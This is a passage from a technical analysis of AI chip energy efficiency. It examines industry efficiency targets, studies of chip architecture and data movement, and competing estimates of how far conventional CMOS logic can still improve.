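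It would be difficult to show that the programme had missed its goal, because Kaarsberg and Shankar use three metrics: energy per bit, per instruction and per application. They give intermediate milestones of 10x in seven years and 100x in 14, and planned to assess progress every two years and begin a second version of the roadmap in spring 2025. Even for AI chips alone, the result depends on which growth rate is used. Epoch AI's figure for leading chips, 40% a year, gives 10.5x after seven years and meets the first milestone, but the 30% a year that NVIDIA's GPUs achieved at 8 bits gives only 6.3x.

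### A thousandfold in ten years

*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets the same 1,000x target but allows half the time, ten years, which requires efficiency to double every year. Its 30 authors work at universities and at companies including NVIDIA, Google, AMD, IBM and OpenAI, and the paper came out of a workshop sponsored by the U.S. National Science Foundation. It also predicts a 100x gain within five years with high confidence and 1,000x within six to ten years with moderate confidence.

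These targets are hard to interpret because they define efficiency as "intelligence per joule", meaning useful capability, insight or task performance per unit of energy, but specify no unit or test. A 1,000x gain is easy if it means less energy for a fixed AI capability. The price of a fixed capability has been falling about 13-fold a year, and if energy per task fell as fast, 1,000x would take less than three years. The target is very hard if it refers to FLOP/J, which would reach only 29x in ten years at 40% annual growth.

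Chen and colleagues suggest that the 1,000x could be the product of about 10x from better algorithms and models, 20x from better use of silicon and advances in silicon itself, and 5x from the rest of the system. Hardware and systems together would therefore have to provide 100x.

Even the 20x for silicon would come only partly from better chips. According to Chen and colleagues, AI systems in real use often run at 5% to 20% of their capacity, and one of their goals for 2035 is at least 60%. Reaching 60% would raise the output of existing chips by 3x to 12x. The energy saving would be smaller, because idle chips draw less power than busy ones. If the saving were as large as the gain in output, new silicon would need to contribute between 1.7x and 6.7x to reach 20x.

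Much of the remaining improvement depends on immature technology. Chen and colleagues expect high-bandwidth memory, chips assembled from smaller pieces and better compilers to help within two to five years. They expect a wait of six to ten years for optical computing, wider use of analogue computing inside memory, dense stacking of logic and memory, and transistors beyond conventional CMOS. They add that new transistors will help only "if manufacturable at scale", and that for many new memory devices, noise and drift in large arrays remain largely unsolved.

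The paper is also a funding proposal. Chen and colleagues call for a national research initiative, new institutes and shared test facilities, all of which would support the kind of work many of them do. A larger target makes a stronger case for funding. Without an agreed test of intelligence per joule, a failure to reach 1,000x would be almost impossible to prove. The 60% utilisation goal is easier to check. So is a separate goal of improving end-to-end energy efficiency by more than 100x, provided that someone specifies the workload and the starting point.

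### AMD's completed goal for 2025

AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in AI GPUs, aimed to make its servers for AI training and scientific computing 30 times more efficient between 2020 and 2025, and reports that it exceeded the target with a gain of 37.85x. AMD's *Advancing Data Center Sustainability* describes the measurement. It covers a node with four GPUs, a host processor and memory, and the workload is matrix multiplication, at high precision for scientific computing and in shorter formats such as FP16 for AI training. AMD divides performance by rated power, adjusts for typical use and data centre overhead, and weights the two kinds of computing by their expected electricity use. AI training accounted for 87% of that electricity in the 2025 calculation.

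Measuring from the MI50 GPU, which was already a generation old, made AMD's goal easier to reach. The Next Platform's *AMD Draws 30X Efficiency Increase Line In The Datacenter Silicon* remarked that this gave the company "a bit of a head start". By AMD's own figures, its next GPU, the MI100, scored 3.9x against that baseline in 2021, and the gain from the MI100 to 2025 is 9.7x.

That is still fast progress, at 77% a year. NVIDIA's chips improved only 2.2x at 16 bits between the A100 and Rubin. But part of AMD's gain came from the one-time addition of matrix units, which the A100 already had in 2020 and AMD's MI50 lacked.

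### AMD's rack-scale goal for 2030

AMD's next goal is a 20x improvement in efficiency between 2024 and 2030, measured over a whole rack. AMD said on an earlier version of its goal page that node-level gains "won't keep pace" with demand. The baseline is a 2024 rack of MI300X GPUs. The power figure covers processors, memory, networking, storage and the fans and pumps inside the rack, but not cooling equipment outside it.

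AMD measures performance with a weighted index rather than a count of operations. For training, arithmetic speed counts for 70%, memory bandwidth for 10% and bandwidth between GPUs for 20%. For inference, the weights are 35%, 50% and 15%. The index gives training and inference equal weight. Including bandwidth makes sense for customers, since slow memory often leaves arithmetic units idle. But a rack with faster memory can score higher without performing more operations per joule at its peak rate.

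AMD also assumes that customers will keep moving to number formats with fewer bits. In its calculation for inference, the share of 16-bit operations falls from 66% in 2024 to 15% in 2026, while the share of 4-bit operations rises from zero to 40%. If halving the number of bits doubles the speed, this shift makes an unchanged chip about 1.7x faster at inference arithmetic. For training, where AMD assumes a slower shift, the same calculation gives a 1.2x speedup.

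AMD's 2025 rack reached 1.7x, slightly below the planned 1.9x. For 2026, AMD estimates 4x, above the plan of about 3x. It changed the performance weights that year and gives only the new ones, so the effect on the score is unclear. The 2026 figure also combines measurements with modelling, because AMD lacked full results for its MI455X GPU in August. AMD expects the final figure to be within 5% of the estimate, which would still be above the plan.

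In its publicity, AMD projects that two racks in 2030 will do the work of 570 racks in 2024, a reduction of almost 300x. Better efficiency accounts for only a factor of 20, and the remaining factor of about 14 comes from putting more power into each rack. AMD's example is a training run that uses 9 gigawatt-hours over two weeks on the 2024 racks and 0.45 gigawatt-hours on the 2030 racks, or about 47 kilowatts per rack in 2024 and 670 in 2030. When it launched the goal, AMD (2025) used a different example, in which more than 275 racks shrank to less than one. The projected 28x cut in carbon emissions combines the 20x from efficiency with a factor of 1.4 from cleaner electricity.

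The largest figure, up to 100x, includes improvements in software, algorithms and models. AMD gave it in 2025 when it announced its 20x goal, which covers only the hardware in its index. The remaining factor of up to five comes from everything outside that index.

The remaining 5x between 2026 and 2030 depends on products that AMD has yet to demonstrate. AMD based its estimate on internal plans for chips and systems, which outsiders can't check. It gains from a high number because it sells these GPUs and, increasingly, complete racks, and a rack-level measure counts gains from the parts it has added to its range. A score below 20 in 2030 would count as a miss, but AMD chooses the weights, the mix of number formats and the typical rack. The goal is still more credible than most because AMD hired an outside energy researcher, Jonathan Koomey, to refine the method, and published the 2025 result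 even though it was behind schedule.

### Why set targets at all

The main argument for shared targets is that they coordinate research by giving everyone a reason to start at the same time. Without a target, each group has reason to wait for the others, because a new kind of memory is of little use until chip designers support it and programmers write software for it. Chen and colleagues describe this "chicken-and-egg" problem among companies that provide services, systems and hardware. They also note that new AI chips often arrive before software is fully tuned for the previous generation.

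Kaarsberg and Shankar take Moore's Law as their precedent. It began as one engineer's observation about the number of transistors on a chip and became a schedule that the whole industry used to plan equipment and research. They hope a simple rule about energy can do the same. A target could then help bring about its own success, even if nobody had good grounds for the number at the start.

The evidence that EES2 has this effect is thin. Kaarsberg and Shankar call it a hypothesis that an ambitious goal will increase competition. Their main example is AMD, which they say raised its goal to 100x by 2027 after signing the pledge. But AMD had set its earlier 30x goal before EES2 existed, so it was already willing to compete on efficiency.

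The 100x figure may not have been a formal goal. AMD's current page lists only the 30x and 20x goals. Tom's Hardware's *AMD shares 30x25 progress* quotes AMD's Sam Naffziger as seeing "a path to massive energy efficiency improvements", which is less than a commitment. Someone summarizing an engineer's hope can easily report it as a company target, and the next person can then report that target as a forecast.

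### Targets mistaken for forecasts

The targets look less alike when restated as growth per year, and most of them count more than hardware.

| Target | Period | Growth per year | What counts besides better hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| EES2, 1,000x | 20 years | 41% | Algorithms and software |
| Chen and colleagues, 1,000x | 10 years | 100% | Better models and higher utilisation |
| AMD, 30x | 2020 to 2025 | 97% | Little, since the test is matrix arithmetic |
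| AMD, 20x | 2024 to 2030 | 65% | A shift to shorter numbers |

EES2 has a target of 1,000x, but its growth rate of 41% a year is the slowest of the four. That rate is almost identical to Epoch AI's 40% for leading AI chips, so on that measure the goal only requires the present trend to last two decades. A headroom estimate should address whether the trend can last that long, but the target is based on the assumption that it can.

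Including software gains in the 1,000x target also makes it easier to reconcile with the 207x ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated for CMOS. If better software provided a 10x gain, hardware would need to provide only 100x, which is below that ceiling.

AMD's 20x target deserves more weight as a forecast, because the company bases it on products it is already designing and will have to report the result within a few years. However, AMD sells those products and controls the measure used to judge them. Its training example implies roughly 0.3 trillion FLOP/J for the 2024 rack and 6 trillion for the 2030 rack, at mixed precision and at the speed the racks actually sustain. Ho and colleagues calculate a ceiling of about 290 trillion FLOP/J at FP16. A 2030 rack that met AMD's target would still be almost 50 times below that ceiling, so neither meeting nor missing the target would test it.

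## What architecture studies find about chip design and data movement

Sales records and targets describe finished products, so they rarely show how much of a gain came from smaller transistors and how much from a better chip design. Architecture studies try to separate the two. Researchers record the operations a real program performs, then use a model to estimate how much time or energy those operations would take on a real or hypothetical chip. By changing only the manufacturing process or only the design, they can estimate how much each contributes.

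### Smaller transistors

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that moving a chip design from 12 nm to 3 nm would speed up typical deep-learning workloads by at most 2.9x if the chip stayed at about 800 square millimetres. The conventional expectation would be 8x, from three process generations that each double the number of transistors. The gain from 7 nm to 3 nm is 1.45x.

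The researchers used six neural networks from MLPerf, including BERT and networks that recognise images and speech. They measured these on two NVIDIA GPUs, the V100 and the A100, and sorted the operations by what held them back. Compute-bound operations keep the arithmetic units busy. Bandwidth-bound operations wait for external memory to deliver data, and latency-bound operations are too small or irregular to keep either busy. The overall speedup follows from Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a task saves only time that the task spends on that part:

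speedup = 1 / (compute share / compute speedup + bandwidth share / bandwidth speedup + latency share / latency speedup)

A 3 nm process fits 6.7 times as many arithmetic units into the same area and runs them about 2.2 times as fast, so compute-bound operations speed up 14.5x. Memory bandwidth doesn't depend on the process, so bandwidth-bound operations don't speed up. Latency-bound operations gain about 2.6x if their speed rises with the square root of transistor density. The researchers estimate that a language model spends 64% of its runtime on compute-bound operations, 26% on bandwidth-bound ones and 10% on latency-bound ones. The new runtime is therefore 0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6, or 34% of the old one, an overall speedup of 2.9x. Bandwidth-bound operations take up three quarters of the new runtime, and even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the overall speedup only to 3.3x.

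The 2.9x is better read as a typical value than as a maximum. The 64% share comes from a hypothetical 3 nm chip, but Amdahl's law needs the shares on the old chip. The article also lists shares measured on the V100, a 12 nm GPU. With those shares, the same formula gives 3.2x for BERT and 1.7x to 4.5x across the six networks.

Other simplifications favour the newer process. The formula doesn't limit power, although a chip with 6.7 times as many transistors, each using 43% as much power, would draw 2.9 times as much power in total, even without a faster clock. In a test on the step from the V100 to the A100, the model predicted speedups of 2.3x for BERT and 1.8x for a recommendation network, while the measured speedups were 2.1x and 1.2x.

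The 2.9x figure is meant to measure only what smaller transistors add. Real chips improve faster because chipmakers also add memory bandwidth. One stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside an AI chip, delivered 307 gigabytes per second in 2016 and delivers 2,048 in 2026, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

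It also measures speed, not energy. According to the scaling figures in *Defying Moore*, a 3 nm transistor draws 2.3 times less power than a 12 nm one, but no less power than a 5 nm one. The cost per transistor also hardly falls between 5 nm and 3 nm.

### A better design on an older process

To isolate the effect of architecture, the same researchers designed a chip called Galileo for the 12 nm process and compared it with newer GPUs. Galileo drops general-purpose features that neural networks don't need, such as a GPU's large register files (small, fast memories next to the arithmetic units). Its caches send data to the cores that will use it without needing a request, and its network can deliver one copy of a number to several cores.

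| | Smaller Galileo and A100 | Larger Galileo and H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm and 7 nm | 12 nm and 5 nm |
| Chip area | 498 and 840 mm² | 830 and 840 mm² |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 324 and 312 trillion | 590 and 756 trillion |
| Galileo's speed advantage, inference / training | 2.5x / 2.2x | 1.4x / 1.1x |
| Galileo's energy advantage, inference / training | 7x / 6x | 3.8x / 3.0x |

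These gains come from keeping Galileo's arithmetic units busier and moving less data. At its rated 350 watts, the larger Galileo peaks at 1.7 trillion FLOP/J, while the version of the H100 in this comparison reaches 2.2 trillion. Galileo would therefore look about 20% worse on peak rate per watt, the usual measure of headroom.

The comparison is also between a simulated chip and real ones, and a simulation leaves out much of what slows a new product down, especially immature software. Galileo has 16 or 32 gigabytes of external memory, compared with 40 or 80 for the GPUs, which would be a serious handicap with today's language models. The larger version was slower than the H100 at training BERT, a task on which the H100 gains from switching to 8-bit numbers.

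How much unused capacity a better design can recover depends on the task. Little is left in large matrix multiplications, where *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that current software already keeps a GPU's matrix units busy for about 95% of cycles. Galileo is good evidence that GPUs wasted much of their capacity on MLPerf's mixture of operations, but weak evidence that a new architecture could triple peak FLOP/J.

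### The accelerator wall

An older study, *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019), was more pessimistic about chip design. Fuchs and Wentzlaff asked what designers could still achieve once transistors stopped improving. They used the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to build a model that predicts a chip's physical potential from its process, area, clock speed and power limit. They then divided each chip's actual improvement by the improvement in its physical potential. They call the result the chip specialization return, and it measures the improvement that must have come from better design and software.

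For chips that mine Bitcoin, throughput per unit area rose 510x in a few years. Better transistors account for 307x of this, which leaves 1.7x for design. Graphics frame rates on GPUs rose by up to 16x, with design contributing between 1.0x and 1.6x. For neural networks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure, the gain from design reached 6x, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute to the field being young. The largest design gains came from switching to a new kind of chip, such as from CPUs to dedicated Bitcoin chips, and they didn't recur.

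Fuchs and Wentzlaff also argue that the options for specialising a chip are finite. In any computation, some operations need the results of others. Extra arithmetic units help until every operation that could run at the same time has its own unit. After that, the longest chain of dependent operations sets the runtime. A designer could replace the whole calculation with a table of stored answers, but the table doubles in size with each additional bit of input, so a 32-bit input needs over four billion entries.

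They estimated the remaining gains by fitting a straight line and a logarithmic curve to the best chips for each application and extending both to 5 nm, which they assumed would be the last process node.

| Application and type of chip | Past gain in performance | Further gain in performance | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding, dedicated chips | 64x | 3x to 130x | 1.2x to 14x |
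| Graphics, GPUs | 16x | 1.4x to 2.5x | 1.4x to 1.7x |
| Image recognition, FPGAs | 22.5x | 2.1x to 3.4x | 2.7x to 3.5x |
| Bitcoin mining, dedicated chips | 600x | 2x to 20x | 1.4x to 5x |

The choice of curve changes the projected performance of video decoding by a factor of more than 40. The ceilings are also out of date, since manufacturers have moved on to 3 nm. The ceiling for neural networks covers image recognition on FPGAs, so it doesn't apply to GPUs that run language models. As a rough comparison, NVIDIA's GPUs gained 4.9x in 8-bit operations per joule between the A100 and Rubin, but only 2.2x at 16 bits. The projected gain of 2.7x to 3.5x lies between the two.

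In a post for SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff wrote that deep learning's returns from specialisation were still improving, while those in mature fields were shrinking. They recommended looking beyond the individual chip to packaging, new kinds of memory and the joint design of whole systems.

### The case for software and architecture

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argued in *There's plenty of room at the Top* that better software, better algorithms and simpler hardware could drive progress after transistors stop shrinking.

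In one demonstration, software changes alone made multiplying two large matrices about 53,000 times faster on the same hardware. A simple Python program took 21,042 seconds. Rewriting it in C made it 18 times faster, and reordering its loops to read memory in sequence made it another 6.5 times faster. Running it on all the processor's cores and using instructions that handle several numbers at once brought the time down to 0.39 seconds. The final program still reached only 42% of the processor's peak rate.

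AI developers already have most of this gain, because they run matrix multiplications through libraries that specialists have tuned for years. Liu and colleagues wrote new matrix multiplication software that was on average 5% faster than the best version in NVIDIA's library on the B200, and 7% faster on a version of the H100. These savings are useful to anyone with a large electricity bill, but they are far smaller than 53,000x.

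More headroom remains in how companies set up their systems. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) modelled GPU energy use to within 3% to 7% of measurements on the A100. It then doubled the GPU's memory capacity, memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed in the model, one at a time. With the software settings unchanged, no upgrade cut energy per token (a word or piece of a word) by more than 6%. With the settings re-optimised, including how many requests a GPU handles together, the best upgrade saved 31%.

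The later evidence fits the caveat in the abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* that the coming gains will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". A badly written program may still have room to improve by a factor of thousands, while a tuned matrix multiplication has room for only a few per cent, so a forecaster can't apply one software multiplier to both.

### What it costs to move a number

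Most of these results depend on data movement, which limits speed and uses energy. The table shows how much energy an A100 uses per 16-bit number, converted from figures that Karfakis and colleagues took from earlier measurements.

| Step on an A100 | Energy | Arithmetic operations for the same energy |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation in a matrix unit | 0.7 pJ | 1 |
| Reading a number from memory inside a GPU core | 25 pJ | 36 |
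| Reading it from the cache that all cores share | 75 pJ | 108 |
| Sending it over a link to another GPU | 128 pJ | 183 |
| Reading it from external memory | 210 pJ | 300 |

*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses figures of 0.52 picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the H100 and 187 picojoules for a 16-bit read from external memory, so one read takes as much energy as about 360 operations. The ratio is higher than on the older GPU in the comparison because the energy per operation fell by 26% between the two, while the energy per memory access fell by only 11%.

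Over a longer period, the energy efficiency of external memory has improved more than its reputation suggests. A blog post from Cadence, which makes chip-design software, summarises Google figures showing that the energy of an external memory access fell 6.3x between 45 nm and 7 nm, while on-chip memory improved only 1.3x to 2.4x. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) concludes that data movement has not kept up with arithmetic, but its own figures show the gap narrowing. An external memory access once took 325 to 650 times as much energy as an arithmetic operation. Moving memory into stacks beside the processor (HBM) brought a large one-time gain, reducing the ratio to about 190 to 340.

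Energy figures for memory also depend on what the measurement includes. Ma and Patterson list a current HBM4 stack at 40 watts and 1,638 gigabytes per second, which works out to 3 picojoules per bit. The A100 figure is 13.1 picojoules per bit, of which the memory uses 4.6 and the path across the GPU uses 8.5, so counting only the memory stack would miss most of the energy.

Comparisons of links between chips can be even more misleading. Cerebras avoids many such links by making one chip from a whole silicon wafer. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) reports that sending data 161 millimetres across this chip takes 34,454 times less energy per byte than sending it between H100s. Wires alone can't explain that difference, because with the capacitance and voltage given earlier, 161 millimetres of ordinary on-chip wire would use about 4 picojoules per bit, half of the A100's 8 picojoules for a link. The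 experimenters subtracted idle power from total power during a transfer, so the H100 result probably includes everything else the GPUs switch on to send data.

### When arithmetic becomes 100 times cheaper

Suppose a chip spends 30% of its energy on arithmetic and 70% on everything else. If arithmetic used 100 times less energy, the same work would take 0.3 + 70 = 70.3 units of energy instead of 100. The whole chip would be only 1.42x more efficient, and eliminating the energy used for arithmetic entirely would raise this only to 1.43x. The estimated gain would be 100x if it covered only the arithmetic unit.

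The share of energy that goes to arithmetic depends mostly on how often the chip reuses each number it fetches. When a language model writes text, the GPU reads a weight from external memory and uses it in one multiplication and one addition for each user in the batch. On the A100, the read takes 210 picojoules and the two operations together take 1.4. If nothing else used energy, arithmetic would take less than 1% of the total with one user, 30% with 64 and 87% with 1,000. Cutting the energy used by arithmetic to a hundredth would therefore raise efficiency by less than 1% with one user, by a factor of 1.4 with 64 and by a factor of 7 with 1,000.

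Large matrix multiplications resemble the 1,000-user case. Liu and colleagues measured one on a B200 with 8-bit numbers and found that data movement used 17.9% of the energy. Reads from the shared cache accounted for 8.0%, external memory for 3.8%, transfers between the GPU's two halves for 3.1% and delivery to the cores for 3.0%. If everything except this data movement used no energy, efficiency would rise 5.6x.

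Engineers can also make data movement more efficient. The next table extends the 30% example with an invented split of the other 70 units. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Arithmetic | On-chip movement | External memory | Links | Total | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 | 15 | 40 | 15 | 100 | 1x |
| Arithmetic 100 times cheaper | 0.3 | 15 | 40 | 15 | 70.3 | 1.4x |
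| Twice as much reuse of fetched data | 0.3 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 50.3 | 2.0x |
| Stacked memory, 2.5 times less energy per bit | 0.3 | 15 | 8 | 15 | 38.3 | 2.6x |
| Optical links, half the energy per bit | 0.3 | 15 | 8 | 7.5 | 30.8 | 3.2x |

Without the lower-energy arithmetic, the other three changes would give a 1.65x gain. Multiplying that by the 1.42x from arithmetic alone gives 2.3x, below the actual 3.2x. Each improvement gives a larger gain once the others have removed their share of the energy, so a forecaster can't estimate the whole chip's gain by multiplying the separate gains.

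### Reuse, stacked memory and optical links

Chips reuse data by working on matrices in square blocks. Multiplying a column of 100 numbers by a row of 100 numbers takes 10,000 multiplications but only 200 fetched numbers. Doubling the width of the block quadruples the multiplications but only doubles the fetches, so each fetched number is used twice as many times. Google's AI chips use a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. According to *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025), this design reuses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of each calculation by more than 10x.

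Larger blocks still help on current GPUs. Liu and colleagues used them to cut data movement's share of energy use on the B200 from 17.9% to 12.6%. Their program needed 0.6% more clock cycles than NVIDIA's best program but finished 5% sooner. The GPU was running at its power limit, so using less energy per cycle let it raise its clock speed.

Reuse is harder to increase when a model writes text. Larger batches make each user wait longer, and a conversation's stored context can't be reused for other users' requests. Many models also send each token to only a few of their groups of weights, so a batch of 64 may use any one weight far fewer than 64 times. Small batches also waste arithmetic, because the GPU pads small matrices with zeros to fill its matrix units. Karfakis and colleagues found that padding can make an A100 perform up to 64 times as many operations as the task needs, and can account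 for a fifth of the energy used to compute and move data.

The 2.5x for stacked memory is the middle of Ma and Patterson's estimate that putting arithmetic units in the bottom layer of an HBM stack would cut power 2x to 3x by shortening the path to the data. The 2.5x may be optimistic for the full path. If stacking saved energy only in the memory itself and left the 8.5 picojoules on the processor side unchanged, the final gain in the table would be 2.6x instead of 3.2x. Stacked chips are also harder to cool because they have less surface area. Ma and Patterson suggest running the arithmetic units slowly and at low voltage, which is acceptable for generating text but poorly suited to training.

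Optical links save the most energy over long distances. The energy needed to send a bit along a wire rises with the wire's length, while light loses very little crossing a data centre. But converting signals to light and back takes energy, so optics can't efficiently replace the millimetre-long wires inside a chip. The halving in the table is an assumption, and on-chip movement accounts for almost half of the energy that remains.

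The gain shrinks again when the estimate includes more than the active AI chips. In Google's breakdown of the 0.24 watt-hours for a median Gemini prompt, those chips account for 0.14. (The 0.10 watt-hours given earlier comes from a separate, narrower estimate.) If the chips became 3.2x more efficient and everything else stayed the same, the prompt would still use 0.144 watt-hours, a 1.7x improvement. The saving would be somewhat larger in practice, because more efficient chips also need less cooling.

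## Physical limits calculated for conventional CMOS

Better chip design can remove wasted work, but the remaining work still requires switching transistors and charging wires. Two calculations from 2023 estimated how little energy this could take in conventional CMOS. Frank and Edwards, of Sandia National Laboratories and the University of Texas at Dallas, found that energy efficiency could improve about 8x, while Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI found that it could improve 207x. The results differ about 25-fold, even though both teams used the 2022 edition of the IRDS roadmap and Frank gave feedback on the Epoch AI paper.

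### A formula for the energy of one operation

Ho and colleagues estimate the energy E of one 4-bit operation by adding the cost of transistors to the cost of wires:

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

The transistor energy, Q_S × N_T, is the energy per switch times the number of transistors that switch. The wire energy is the number of wires times the CV² energy of charging and discharging each one, where C is the capacitance per metre times the wire's length. Each quantity has a range of values that an ideal future chip might reach.

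| Quantity | Range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Q_S, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| N_T, transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| C_L, wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F |
| L, average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| N, wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

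The range for Q_S comes from the Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability. Earlier analyses put the minimum energy for irreversible switching between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and Ho and colleagues raise the upper end slightly.

The estimate of N_T starts from a 4-bit multiplier made of 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, which needs 368 transistors. It lowers this to 300 because designers can save transistors by optimising the circuit as a whole. Typically only 10% of these switch in each cycle, which gives 30 per operation. The upper end of 3,000 assumes that all 300 switch and that control circuits add another factor of ten. The H100 suggests a similar overhead, with about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times the 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

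The wire estimates assume one wire for each transistor that switches, with a length five times the gate pitch (the spacing between neighbouring transistors). The roadmap's projected pitch of 38 nm in 2037 gives the upper length of 190 nm, and an assumed pitch of 2.5 nm gives the lower length of 12.5 nm. Capacitance ranges from today's value down to a tenth of it, and voltage from the roadmap's 0.6 volts down to 0.1 volts.

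The formula leaves out leakage, data storage and the brief short circuit that occurs while a gate switches. It also covers only digital, charge-based, mostly irreversible chips that have separate memory and logic and use no engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes.

### From the formula to 207x

Ho and colleagues combine the ranges using Monte Carlo sampling. A program repeatedly draws a value for each quantity and calculates the energy. The draws are uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a wire count between 30 and 300 is as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. Because some quantities may depend on each other, the program also correlates the draws by a random amount in a random direction. The results have a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule and a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude.

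Putting the midpoints into the formula gives 9.3 × 10¹⁵, about twice the sampled result. The sampled result is lower because the formula adds the energy used by the transistors and the wires, so if either uses a lot, the total is high even when the other uses little.

(The paper prints 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule as the range for wires alone, but its own parameters give 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The sampling uses the parameters themselves, so the error probably doesn't affect the main result.)

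Dividing the sampled mean by 16 to convert it to 16-bit operations gives a 207x improvement over the H100. The range within one standard deviation is about 40x to 1,000x, which Epoch AI rounds to "50 to 1000x" in its summary of *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. The 8x from Frank and Edwards is two standard deviations below the central estimate, so it is unlikely but possible under the model.

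### From a transistor to a logic node

Frank and Edwards start from the circuits that chipmakers expect to build and calculate the energy of a logic node, which consists of a gate's output, the wire attached to it and the inputs of the gates it drives. On the IRDS roadmap, this energy stops falling at around 0.2 femtojoules by about 2030, which is roughly half of today's value and so a 2x improvement. They estimate that another factor of about four would remain before thermal noise becomes a problem, for a total of 8x.

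Frank and Edwards estimate that a node uses 30 to 40 times as much energy as the transistors in its gate. The newest transistors carry current through thin strips of silicon called nanosheets. Frank (2022), in *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing*, estimates that switching one nanosheet in 2037 will move about 14 electrons. At 0.6 volts, this takes about 4 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. An inverter, the simplest gate, has two transistors with up to four nanosheets each, so switching all eight takes about 34 eV. Multiplying by 30 to 40 gives 1,000 to 1,350 eV, a range that includes 0.2 femtojoules (1,250 eV).

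The overhead looks larger when the starting point is smaller. Frank (2022), in *The Reversible Computing Scaling Path*, starts from a single transistor of the minimum width and finds an overhead of 375x to 600x in the industry's 2015 roadmap. He lists its main causes:

| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Transistors are wider than the minimum, for speed | 10x to 20x |
| Parts of the transistor other than the gate add capacitance | about 2x |
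| Each input of a gate drives two transistors | about 2x |
| Each output feeds several other gates | about 3x |
| Wires add capacitance | about 2x |

These rounded factors multiply to between 240x and 480x. Frank argues that designers can't simply remove this overhead, so a limit for a bare transistor implies a much higher limit for working logic.

*Industry perspective* (Frank and Edwards, 2025) repeats the main conclusion that the roadmaps show gate-level efficiency rising only about twofold over the next dozen years. Frank now works for Vaire Computing, which develops reversible chips and would benefit if customers believed that conventional CMOS was close to its limits. Anyone can check the twofold figure against a public roadmap, but the extra factor of four depends more on Frank's own judgement about noise.

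### The thermal-noise argument

A transistor switches by raising or lowering an energy barrier that electrons must cross. When it is off, heat still carries some electrons over the barrier, which causes leakage. Current can change at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts, so a millionfold difference between on and off needs at least 0.36 volts, or 14 kT for each electron in the channel. A channel with several electrons therefore needs tens of kT.

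Heat also makes the charge on the gate fluctuate, which raises and lowers the barrier. Frank estimates that these fluctuations become significant when the gate energy of a minimum-width transistor falls below 1 to 2 eV, or about 40 to 80 kT. Leakage then rises and the transistor performs worse.

The typical noise voltage on a capacitance C is the square root of kT/C, so a larger capacitance fluctuates less. The 14-electron nanosheet has a capacitance of about 4 attofarads (10⁻¹⁸ farads), so its noise would be about 33 millivolts, enough to change its leakage by a factor of 3.6. A whole node holding 0.2 femtojoules at 0.6 volts has a capacitance of at least 550 attofarads and noise of less than 3 millivolts, which changes leakage by about 10%. Noise is therefore a serious problem at these energies only if a channel can fluctuate separately from the rest of its node. Frank and Edwards say this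 could matter over short timescales but present it as an open question.

The position of the limit is also uncertain. In Frank's February 2022 talk, the roadmap ended at about 2 eV per minimum-width gate, which left at most a factor of two before noise became serious. The later slides give a factor of about four. The 8x figure is best read as a warning about where problems may start, so it is a weaker ceiling than the Landauer limit.

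Once lowering the supply voltage starts to cause errors, they quickly become common. Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series*, simulated individual electrons hopping through the transistors of a circuit that stores one bit. The average time between accidental flips grew exponentially with the square of the supply voltage. Chaining several copies of the circuit together made the bit more stable, but raising the voltage achieved the same stability with less energy. The simulations cover only total supply voltages of 57 to 72 millivolts, because flips at higher voltages are too rare to simulate.

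Engineers can already measure thermal noise in modern circuits. In *Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits*, Freitas, Massarelli and colleagues (2026) built small circuits in an advanced TSMC process and ran them at about 140 millivolts. Thermal fluctuations accounted for around 70% of the measured signal power. However, they amplified the noise by holding the circuits between logical 0 and 1, which a logic designer would avoid.

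### Why the results differ

The two teams roughly agree about the energy for a bare transistor but disagree about what to add to it. Ho and colleagues use a midpoint of 1.1 eV for Q_S, which is within the range of 1 to 2 eV where Frank expects noise to become significant.

The Epoch AI formula includes some of Frank's overhead under other names. N_T counts every transistor that switches, so it already covers the two transistors per input and the three gates per output. The formula has a separate term for wires, which roughly doubles the total at the midpoints, as in Frank's list. It has no term for transistors wider than the minimum or for the extra capacitance around them. Together, those two factors come to between 20x and 40x.

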